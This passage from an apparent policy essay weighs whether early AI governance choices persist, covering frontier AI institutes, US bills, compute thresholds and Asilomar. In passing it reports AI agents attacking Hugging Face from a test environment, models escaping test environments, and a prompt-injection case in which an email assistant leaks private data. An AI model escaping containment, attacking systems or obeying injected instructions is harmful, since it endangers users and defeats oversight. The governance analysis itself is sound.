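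Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated every strategy high for its emphasis on economic development, and six of the thirteen national strategies low for attention to safety. When governments discussed risks, they mostly discussed present ones, such as disinformation and bias, and said little about the concentration of power or the loss of human oversight. Iluobe and Selvan also note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

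These findings cover what African governments say about AI and which forums they have missed, but not how absence later affects those countries, which is the part of the argument that depends on early choices having lasting effects. Testing that part would require comparing countries that helped write a rule with similar countries that did not, to see whose later laws suited them better. Iluobe and Selvan cite research that found safety tests from elsewhere do not work reliably in African settings. This suggests that inherited rules would fit badly, but it doesn't show that countries have to inherit them.

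GPAI provides some direct evidence that early agreements affect countries that join later. The OECD (2024) said that the merged partnership would welcome developing countries "committed to the OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence", the document that contains the Principles. Countries that join now have an equal say in how the partnership works, but they must first accept a text that other governments adopted in 2019. Because the text is general and non-binding, accepting it constrains them little. They would be much more constrained if they had to accept existing rules on who may buy advanced chips or use the most capable models.

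The history of intellectual property is better evidence that countries can inherit costly rules, but it points to a lack of power as the cause, rather than arriving late. Developing countries wanted to deal with the subject at the UN Conference on Trade and Development. Cihon and colleagues recount that developed countries moved it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Developing countries protested but could not stop them.

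Early participation may still help a country learn the subject, find allies and notice when a draft doesn't suit it. But there is little evidence that it gives weak countries control over the result. The governments that wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons took part in the talks for years and had the support of most of the conference in November 2026, but they could not keep the word "negotiate" in the text.

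## Whether frontier AI needs institutions of its own

When governments became alarmed about frontier AI in 2023, none of the international bodies that had worked on AI in 2018–2020 could test a model for them. The Global Partnership on AI ran expert projects, the OECD maintained a set of principles, and the weapons talks dealt with a different problem. By early 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union had each set up a new body for frontier models. This looks like evidence against the claim that early choices have lasting effects, since governments seem to have built what they needed when they needed it. The strength of that evidence depends on why frontier AI needed new bodies and how new those bodies really were.

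### Why frontier models might need separate treatment

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made the main case for separate rules. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could severely threaten public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. They wrote "could" because they wanted regulators to act before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous.

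Their starting point was that dangerous capabilities can appear without warning. A model's overall error rate falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but its ability at a particular task can improve abruptly. Researchers had seen this with arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, though some dispute whether such jumps are real. A model can also improve after its release. Users of early language models got better answers by asking for step-by-step reasoning, and customers can train a model further on their own data or connect it to other software. Therefore, a test before release can't cover everything the model will later be able to do.

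Safeguards are also unreliable once many people use a model. Developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around this training. Someone can also attack a model through its ordinary tasks. For example, an email assistant might read a message with hidden instructions and send its user's private data to the attacker.

Capabilities spread quickly, too. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted its weights online. Other scientists took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Anderljung and colleagues warned that their examples might not be typical, but even two years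 is less than the EU took to pass its AI Act.

Most AI rules at the time applied to particular uses. A medicines regulator can check a diagnostic tool and a transport regulator can check a self-driving car, but neither has much reason to examine the general model underneath both. Neither has power over a criminal who uses the same model to attack a hospital's computers. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulators need to oversee a frontier model from development onward, because somebody could steal it before release.

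Events in 2026 support much of this. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was suddenly far better at attacking software than the company's previous model. The attack on Hugging Face in July began inside an OpenAI test environment, which a regulator of finished products would not have been monitoring. But Anthropic found Mythos Preview's new ability before releasing it, so testing can catch a sudden jump.

A specialised body also has practical advantages. Few people can test a frontier model properly, and many of them work for the companies that build such models. A government that spreads its few experts over a dozen agencies may leave each with too few to do the work. Developers will also hesitate to show an unreleased model to a dozen offices, any of which could leak it. And a small team can start within months, whereas Europe's standards committees took more than three years to produce the first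 harmonised standard for the AI Act.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to organise the writing of safety standards, find out what developers are building and make sure developers comply. They considered voluntary certificates, fines and licences. A licence to release a model might work like drug approval. They compared a licence to develop one to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before a test flight. They thought only the highest-risk work could justify licensing, and that premature rules might become hard to change before anyone understood the technology. Stix and Maas had hoped in 2020 that early choices would persist, but Anderljung and colleagues saw that persistence as a danger.

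None of this strictly requires a new agency. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues declined to say which new or existing agencies should supervise frontier developers. As they argue, frontier models need rules and skills that most regulators lacked in 2023, but a government could add those to an agency it already has. The case for a separate body therefore rests mainly on the practical reasons of staff, secrecy and speed.

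### Certifying countries instead of companies

A developer could avoid one country's rules by moving to a country with weaker ones. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international system to close this gap. It leaves out military AI, on which Trager and colleagues expected slower progress.

They took their model from three existing organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the International Maritime Organization does the same for shipping. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. All three rely on their members for enforcement. For example, if a country's oversight falls short of the aviation standards, the American aviation authority can ban that country's airlines from the United States.

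For AI, the system would work as follows:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators at home. These license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres.
2. A group of countries founds an International AI Organization, which agrees minimum standards with the national regulators.
3. The organisation audits each country, and certifies it if its laws meet the standards and its regulator can enforce them.
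4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also refuse to export advanced chips and models to uncertified countries.

Suppose a country with lax rules attracts a developer that wants to avoid safety tests. The auditors find that the country's regulator never inspects anyone, so they refuse to certify the country. The developer then can't buy new chips from certified countries, and nobody can sell products built on its models there. The government has to tighten its rules or lose the industry it hoped to attract.

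Trager and colleagues suggested making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. If every member's domestic law already contains the restrictions, punishment happens unless a government makes an effort to prevent it. But the arrangement could unravel if one large market left.

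Certifying countries also keeps international inspectors out of AI laboratories. Some states are thought to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets, and governments with leading AI companies would fear losing AI secrets in a similar way.

The hardest part is controlling software at a border. A port can detain a ship, but anyone with an internet connection can use a model hosted in another country. Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026, when it could obey the American export controls only by switching off two models for everyone. The great powers also agree less about AI than about air safety. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to settle the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Britain held that summit in November 2023, but the organisation still does not exist three years later.

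The threshold they suggested as an example, licences for models that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, is also dated, though they expected it to need adjusting. The EU's strictest duties now begin at ten times that figure and California's at a hundred times.

The plan includes a new organisation but would build on existing ones. Trager and colleagues wanted regulators to start from cooperation already under way, including the Global Partnership on AI and the OECD's work with the G7. They also expected the new organisation to work with ISO, whose standard on AI management systems was then a draft.

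### Building AGI jointly, or deciding later

A more radical idea is for several governments to sponsor and oversee a joint project to build AGI. The philosopher William MacAskill discussed this idea in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. He concentrated on a coalition of democracies that includes the United States.

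MacAskill compared this coalition with three alternatives. Regulated private companies would probably innovate more, but they might also race one another, whereas a single project could leave more time for safety. An American government project would be less bureaucratic and might keep secrets more easily. A United Nations project would have more legitimacy and a better chance of including China, but it would need more concessions to authoritarian governments, and the Security Council could deadlock. He preferred the coalition but was not confident in that view. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as closer to work in progress, and the organisation does not plan to pursue the area further.

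A few days later, MacAskill (2026) suggested a less demanding plan in *Idea*. Governments would use technical benchmarks to define a threshold for the start of an intelligence explosion, and a panel of experts would confirm when AI had crossed it. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention.

This plan is nearly the opposite of embedding rules early, because it leaves almost every decision until people know what they are facing and might have advanced AI to help them deliberate. But it still depends on one early choice, since the United States would have to commit to the threshold and the pause beforehand. It would then have to keep that commitment when it had the most to lose by stopping, and the history of company promises to pause is not encouraging.

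### The case for adapting what exists

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI resembles electricity or the internet. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, which would give existing institutions time to keep people in control. Aalborg University, which assigns the essay in a course on AI governance, says Denmark can rely mostly on adapting its existing rules if AI is normal in this sense, but may need entirely new institutions if it isn't.

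Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control, because they think such measures will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. They do not oppose regulation in general. According to a review in Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend recent work, their argument does not extend to laws on present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. In a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but argues that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

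Narayanan and Kapoor prefer building resilience, meaning defences that limit harm from any source, over controlling models. To reduce email fraud, for example, it makes more sense to improve email filters than to restrict a model, because the model can't distinguish a marketing department's request for a persuasive message from a thief's. Anderljung and colleagues say much the same about disinformation, where the harm depends on a context that the developer can't see. They also want DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which is a form of resilience.

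The disagreement is about harms that no later safeguard would stop. A filter can catch a fraudulent email, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without passing through any regulated industry. The essay also assumes that people will be slow to put AI to use, which fast progress in capabilities doesn't directly refute. But a few people with one very capable model could do a great deal of damage long before most businesses have adopted anything like it.

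General laws can cover some of this. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on laws not written for AI, and the threat of such lawsuits may make other companies more careful. But courts act after the harm, and Trager and colleagues point out that in the United States it may be difficult even to establish the right to sue over many AI harms. A developer also can't compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

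A new body could make capture by industry more likely. If it supervises only a handful of companies, it depends on them for information and access, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Companies also try to influence the rules before the body exists. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Critics of licensing could add that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the 24 people who contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*. Large companies can afford licences more easily than their smaller rivals can. Older agencies can be captured too, but an agency that supervises many industries depends less on any one of them.

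New bodies can also blur responsibility. By December 2026, the successor to the American AI Safety Institute was testing models, and the export control office had shown that it could block them. The Director of National Intelligence leads a third body, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that this group gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It is unclear who would decide whether a company could release a model that passed the government's tests but worried the auditors.

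### What governments built

The three main bodies for frontier AI differ a good deal in what they can do and where they came from.

| Body | Founded | Host | Legal powers over developers | What it took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute (AI Security Institute since February 2025) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None when founded | A taskforce from earlier in 2023, but little from the AI bodies of 2018 |
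| US AI Safety Institute (Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025) | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | None when founded | Its host's work on AI standards and risk since 2019 |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Can demand information, evaluate models, order their withdrawal and impose fines | The Commission's existing AI staff and the AI Act |

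Britain built its institution for frontier AI almost from scratch, although it already had an Office for AI and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, both set up in 2018. A White Paper of March 2023 left AI mainly to existing regulators and, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, proposed a central government function to monitor how this was working. A month later the government announced a separate £100 million taskforce on the most capable models. It modelled this on the taskforce that had obtained Covid vaccines, and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November.

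The institute's staff included people who had worked on AI governance before it was founded. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had years of experience in the field and was one of the six lead contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation*. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

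The Biden administration placed its own institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency that dates from 1901. Much of NIST's work on AI began with President Trump's 2019 order to plan the government's part in AI standards and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the framework in January 2023, and ten months later the agency was an obvious host for a new institute. This is one of the clearest links between early choices and a frontier AI body, but those decisions may not have made much difference, since the White House might have chosen NIST anyway because its job is measurement.

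The American institute outlasted Biden's AI order, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted it to be the industry's main contact in government, to study demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, and to assess foreign AI systems. The conversion was partial, because the institute stayed in the same agency and kept testing models, but its purpose shifted from safety towards national security and competition with other countries.

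The EU's AI Office is the least new of the three, because the Commission created it largely by reorganising the directorate that already handled AI policy. The directorate's officials had worked on the 2021 bill, and its head, Lucilla Sioli, became head of the Office. The Office then hired technical specialists and set up a unit for AI safety. In 2023 the European Parliament had instead proposed making the AI Office a separate EU body, with tasks such as issuing opinions and guidance.

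The AI Office is also the only one of the three that was backed by a law from the start. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power more than five years after it published its bill, whereas the British taskforce was at work within months.

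Early choices seem to matter most for legal powers, because a government can rarely create them quickly, though it can hire experts quickly if somebody has already trained them. When the American government decided to block two models in June 2026, it used a statute from 2018, because its new institute had no power to block anything.

### The bills before Congress

In December 2026 Congress had three main proposals for giving an American regulator such powers. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

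The oldest proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the first version, which reached the House of Representatives on 23 July with five cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would have given larger developers more duties. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have had to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

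Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The bill would create a full licensing system, in which a company needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organisations to check models. Hashim and colleagues think the licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

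The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. That would close the gap the EU's law leaves for internal models. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

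None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but Trump could still veto them.

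Several other proposals would build on existing bodies. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes principles from the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. A bill promoted by Rep. Whitesides's office would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate to let the government, rather than AI companies, set safety standards.

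Whoever sets the standards will need reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and found that its most important duties, including audits and evaluations of severe risks, relied on methods that did not yet exist. Anderljung and colleagues had pointed out the lack of good evaluation methods three years earlier. A regulator that could block models but not test them properly would have to guess which ones to block. This is a good reason to build on CAISI, which has been testing models since 2024, rather than start another office.

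### Telling inheritance from a fresh start

Someone can believe without contradiction that frontier AI needs its own institutions and that early choices will shape them, and several people seem to hold both views. Jess Whittlestone, who criticised the near-term and long-term labels in 2020, was a lead contributor to *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Cihon and Dafoe gave feedback on it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2019 paper on bridging near-term and long-term concerns and the plan for certifying countries.

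The two views would conflict only if new institutions took nothing from old ones. A new body needs a host, staff, definitions and a legal basis, and it usually takes at least some of these from existing institutions. The creation of the AI Office is therefore compatible with path dependence, just as a new railway line is if it uses Stephenson's gauge.

But this makes path dependence too easy to defend. Every organisation inherits something, so an inheritance is weak evidence of path dependence unless it changed what the organisation does. To support the claim about 2018–2020, it must also date from those years. NIST's measurement practices and the product-safety law behind the AI Act are both much older than AI governance.

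Other inheritances are too recent to show long-term effects. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10²⁶ computing operations as a level that perhaps no model had yet reached. President Biden's order used that figure a few months later, and California put it into law in 2025. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows it in the July version of the federal bill. The shared number is good evidence of copying, because there is no natural reason to choose exactly that one.

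The federal bill's definition of catastrophic risk also resembles California's. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An earlier federal draft left out the words "single incident", which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* listed as a difference from the state laws, but the July text includes them. Rules for frontier AI clearly carry over into later rules, but these rules began in 2023 or later.

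Awkward features are better evidence of inheritance than sensible ones, because two groups are less likely to arrive independently at the same odd choice than at the same good idea. For example, the EU's duties for frontier models start only when a model goes on the market, as in product-safety law. Lawmakers designing a frontier law from scratch might well have started them during development, as Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023.

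Staff records would also help, because a few well-known names, such as Leung's, can't show how much an institute owes to earlier work. Better evidence would be how many of its first hundred employees had worked on AI governance before 2021, and whether those employees wrote its first tests or mainly learned the subject from colleagues who came from AI companies.

Researchers could also compare countries. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea all set up AI safety institutes in 2024. If countries with active AI offices in 2019 created institutes sooner, or gave them more power, than similar countries without such offices, the early offices probably helped. The comparison would have to allow for wealth, because rich countries are more likely to have both. Britain's experience is a reason not to assume a link, since its government had two AI bodies from 2018 and largely bypassed them.

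Another test is to imagine what would have happened without each early choice. The British institute would probably look much as it does now without the bodies set up in 2018. Without the 2019 order and the 2020 Act, the American institute might still be at NIST, but NIST would have been doing less work on AI when it arrived. The AI Office would probably have no power to fine a frontier developer without the 2021 bill.

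The proposals in Congress suggest that opportunities to influence AI policy can recur. Stix and Maas wrote in 2020 that the window for doing so was closing. In July 2026, Representative Scott Peters said in support of the FRONTIER Act that "the window to get AI policy right is closing" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Three months later, Hashim thought the window felt wide open. If Congress creates a regulator, people who missed the first opportunity will have a chance to choose its powers, though the draft will probably already include the Commerce Department, CAISI and the figure of 10²⁶.

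## How to tell whether an early choice will help or harm

People who can choose a regulator's powers also need to know which powers would make AI safer. The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, explains why this is hard. While a technology is new, people can still change its course, but they can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, companies have invested, users have formed habits and change has become expensive. The openness that Stix and Maas valued in 2020 therefore came at a time when much about AI's effects was still unknown.

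The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* proposed a middle course of studying what current research might lead to in the next 5 to 15 years. These developments might be close enough to predict from present trends but far enough away that nobody had yet built a business on them. The proposal cites work from 2020, so if it dates from that year, the period it covers is about 2025 to 2035. One of its examples, fake online personas that use advanced language models, was a good choice of subject, but ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, before that period began.

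Fast progress narrows this "sweet spot" from both sides. Present trends become a poor guide to the future sooner, and new products spread sooner, but governments don't write laws any faster. If experts can foresee a development only two years ahead, a law that takes more than three years to pass, as the EU's AI Act did, will arrive after it.

### Why a lasting rule can be worth nothing

An invented example shows how much depends on direction. Suppose a legislature passes a rule eight years before advanced AI arrives. The rule has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year, which gives it a 66 per cent chance of surviving all eight. If it survives, there is a 50 per cent chance that it still bears on the AI systems of the time. If it does, it is 70 per cent likely to help and 30 per cent likely to do an equal amount of harm. The expected effect is

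0.95⁸ × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) ≈ 0.13,

or about 13 per cent of the full benefit, which is what the rule would achieve if it were certain to survive, stay relevant and help. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Expected effect (share of full benefit) |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| The rule is certain to survive | 20% |
| The rule is 90% likely to help and 10% likely to harm | 27% |
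| The possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit | 3% |
| The rule is equally likely to help or harm | 0 |
| The rule is 30% likely to help and 70% likely to harm | −13% |

With these figures, choosing the rule more carefully adds more than making it permanent. If the rule is as likely to harm as to help, its expected effect is zero however long it lasts, and if harm is more likely, making it last longer makes the expected effect worse.

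### What funders and researchers said

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, often couldn't tell whether achieving an AI governance goal would be good or bad in the long run. Luke Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty" in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

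Muehlhauser compared two imaginary grants of $1 million, each with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The first otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. The second also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, which reduces its expected value to 20. He wrote that sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether the overall effect will be good or bad, was often enough to stop the foundation from prioritising a goal, and that he met it more often in AI governance than in technical research on AI alignment.

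The foundation had no concrete list of policy goals at the time. It paid mainly for research, training and advice, which fits Dafoe's doubts about detailed plans. It also backed a few aims it had come to favour, such as better methods for gaining confidence that an advanced AI system is safe. People who receive such training can also do harm, but they can change their minds as they learn more.

Muehlhauser's example of successful technology governance was the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states dismantle or secure their nuclear weapons and had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. In 1991, a group of experts led by Ash Carter briefed two US senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus among senators within three to four weeks, according to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's original post. Muehlhauser used the case only to show that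 governance can have a large effect, but it also shows how much easier it is to judge late in the process whether a choice will help or harm. By 1991, the danger was a known stock of weapons in a collapsing state. Carter's group needed to be ready, but it did not need to predict the collapse decades earlier.

Some uncertainty about AI has since diminished. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that risks that were hypothetical a year earlier, such as AI models exploiting unknown software flaws, are now documented. But governments still face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma": acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

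Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think that laws like California's can ease this dilemma, because they make companies disclose how they manage risks and let officials check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly considers compulsory transparency the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It is easier to judge whether such a law will help or harm than whether a ban will, since good information is useful whether AI turns out more or less dangerous than expected. But a badly designed reporting duty can still do harm by discouraging companies from looking for faults. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also expect California's first decisions about details, such as which companies to cover, to affect how the state manages risk for years.

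Starting with a transparency law has not so far stopped California from considering stronger measures. On 18 November 2026, less than fourteen months after the law was signed, the state published recommendations for much stricter rules. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments. Some of these were publicly known, so the reports that companies file under the law may have contributed little to the change of policy.

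Researchers are still unsure whether early choices will help or harm further into the future. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill lists many actions that might improve the long-term future, but expects a number of them to be misguided or even harmful.

### Asilomar and the rules that followed

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 also had to act before they knew how dangerous their work was. They had learned to move genes from one species into the cells of another, and some feared they might create new diseases. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. At Asilomar, 150 people from 15 countries recommended going ahead with most of the work, with precautions.

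*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) describes the rules that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major funder of American medical research, then issued in mid-1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the others to one of four levels of physical security. The lowest level was equivalent to an ordinary hospital laboratory, and at the highest, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

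In June 1977, experts at a workshop agreed that the bacterium most laboratories used was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Even so, the NIH did not relax the rules until December 1978, eighteen months later. It published two drafts, held hearings and mailed the second draft to more than 2,500 people. Fredrickson calls this a "long struggle" in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*.

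The new guidelines exempted the safest experiments and lowered the security level for most others. They also let anyone propose a revision, which the NIH published at least 30 days before a regular meeting of its advisory committee. The committee discussed it in public and voted, and an NIH official made the final decision. The NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months until at least August 1982. By 1983 scientists in thousands of laboratories had used the technique, and nobody had demonstrated a hazard.

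With hindsight the NIH's first guidelines, issued in 1976, were too strict, but the mistake did fairly little harm because the NIH could correct it. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If Congress had written the guidelines into law, the NIH might have needed its help to relax them. The drawback of this flexibility was that private companies followed the guidelines only voluntarily, except where a state or city made them compulsory.

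Asilomar is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem. Evidence about recombinant DNA was reassuring, so the NIH mostly had to loosen its rules, and the scientists who followed them had good reason to support that. Recent evidence about frontier AI has been more worrying, and companies have much less reason to support stricter rules. The case therefore shows that regular review can correct excessive caution, but leaves open whether it can also correct leniency.

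### Thresholds for computing power

Thresholds for computing power have a practical advantage, because developers can estimate how much computing power a model will use before training starts, whereas nobody can measure its dangerous abilities before it exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends such thresholds as objective, but accepts that new training techniques would soon make any fixed number outdated.

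| Rule | Threshold (computing operations) | Who can change it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Biden's order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | The president | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | The European Commission | Unchanged |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | The state legislature, after yearly advice | Unchanged; first advice due by 1 January 2027 |

New York also uses a threshold of 10²⁶, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). These thresholds become outdated mainly because the computing power used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold that covers only a few leading models when lawmakers choose it will soon cover many more.

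The EU can respond quickly because the Commission can change its threshold for "systemic" AI models without a new law. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to show that a model above the threshold should not count as systemic. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had still not committed to changing it.

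California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The law firm Orrick explains this requirement as a precaution against the law gradually covering more developers than lawmakers intended (*California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025).

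An old threshold can also cover too little. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a model with frontier capabilities while staying below the threshold. A developer can train a smaller existing model further, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing model, or let the finished model use much more computing power when it answers a question. None of the laws it compares imposes a duty based on computing power used after training.

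These two errors call for opposite remedies. Raising the threshold would spare developers of fairly harmless models, but it would also miss more of the efficient, capable ones. The EU can designate a model below its threshold as risky, which reduces this danger if officials notice the model in time. Basing the threshold on spending instead of computing power doesn't solve the problem. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, but those figures will also become outdated as training gets cheaper.

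Experts also disagree on how much computation AI training should be allowed to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit training above a set limit. Those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

### Rules that expire or come up for review

If people can't tell in advance whether a rule will help, they can at least make a harmful one easier to remove. In the invented example above, helpful and harmful rules both had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year. Suppose a good review process lowers that chance to 85 per cent for harmful rules only. The expected effect then rises from 13 to 19 per cent of the full benefit. If the rule is equally likely to help or harm, the expected effect rises from zero to about 10 per cent, so review can make an early choice worthwhile even then.

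A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill suggests adding such clauses to all major new laws and institutions, for example after 20 years. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every law naturally expires after 19 years. These periods look long for AI, because training runs that double every six months grow about 250-fold in four years. MacAskill also suggests letting a law expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years, which would bring the decision on renewal forward if progress sped up.

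Governments can also agree from the start that an arrangement is temporary. They founded Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent terms began after five years, and the new terms took effect four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Similar terms would also reduce the risk of getting stuck with a badly designed world body for AI.

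Modular rules put a lasting duty in the law and leave the details to a document that officials can change more easily. The EU's threshold works this way, but its history shows that the power to revise a number is not enough if nobody uses it. The Commission can change the number itself but has no yearly deadline for doing so. California's department has one but can only give advice. The NIH could change its guidelines and also held regular meetings where outsiders could raise a problem. Paz (2025) adds in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that companies redesign their products to fit legal categories, which is another reason to revise rules often. A threshold may therefore work well in its first year and badly once developers have learned to stay below it.

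The main objection to temporary rules is that they may lapse just when people need them. American export law had such a gap between 2001 and 2018, when presidents relied mainly on emergency powers. If Congress had given the 2018 Act a five-year limit, the government's power to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026 would have depended on a renewal in 2023. Expiry dates can also do more harm than good if they remove good and bad rules alike. In the invented example, giving every rule an 85 per cent chance of surviving each year would reduce the expected effect from 13 to 5 per cent.

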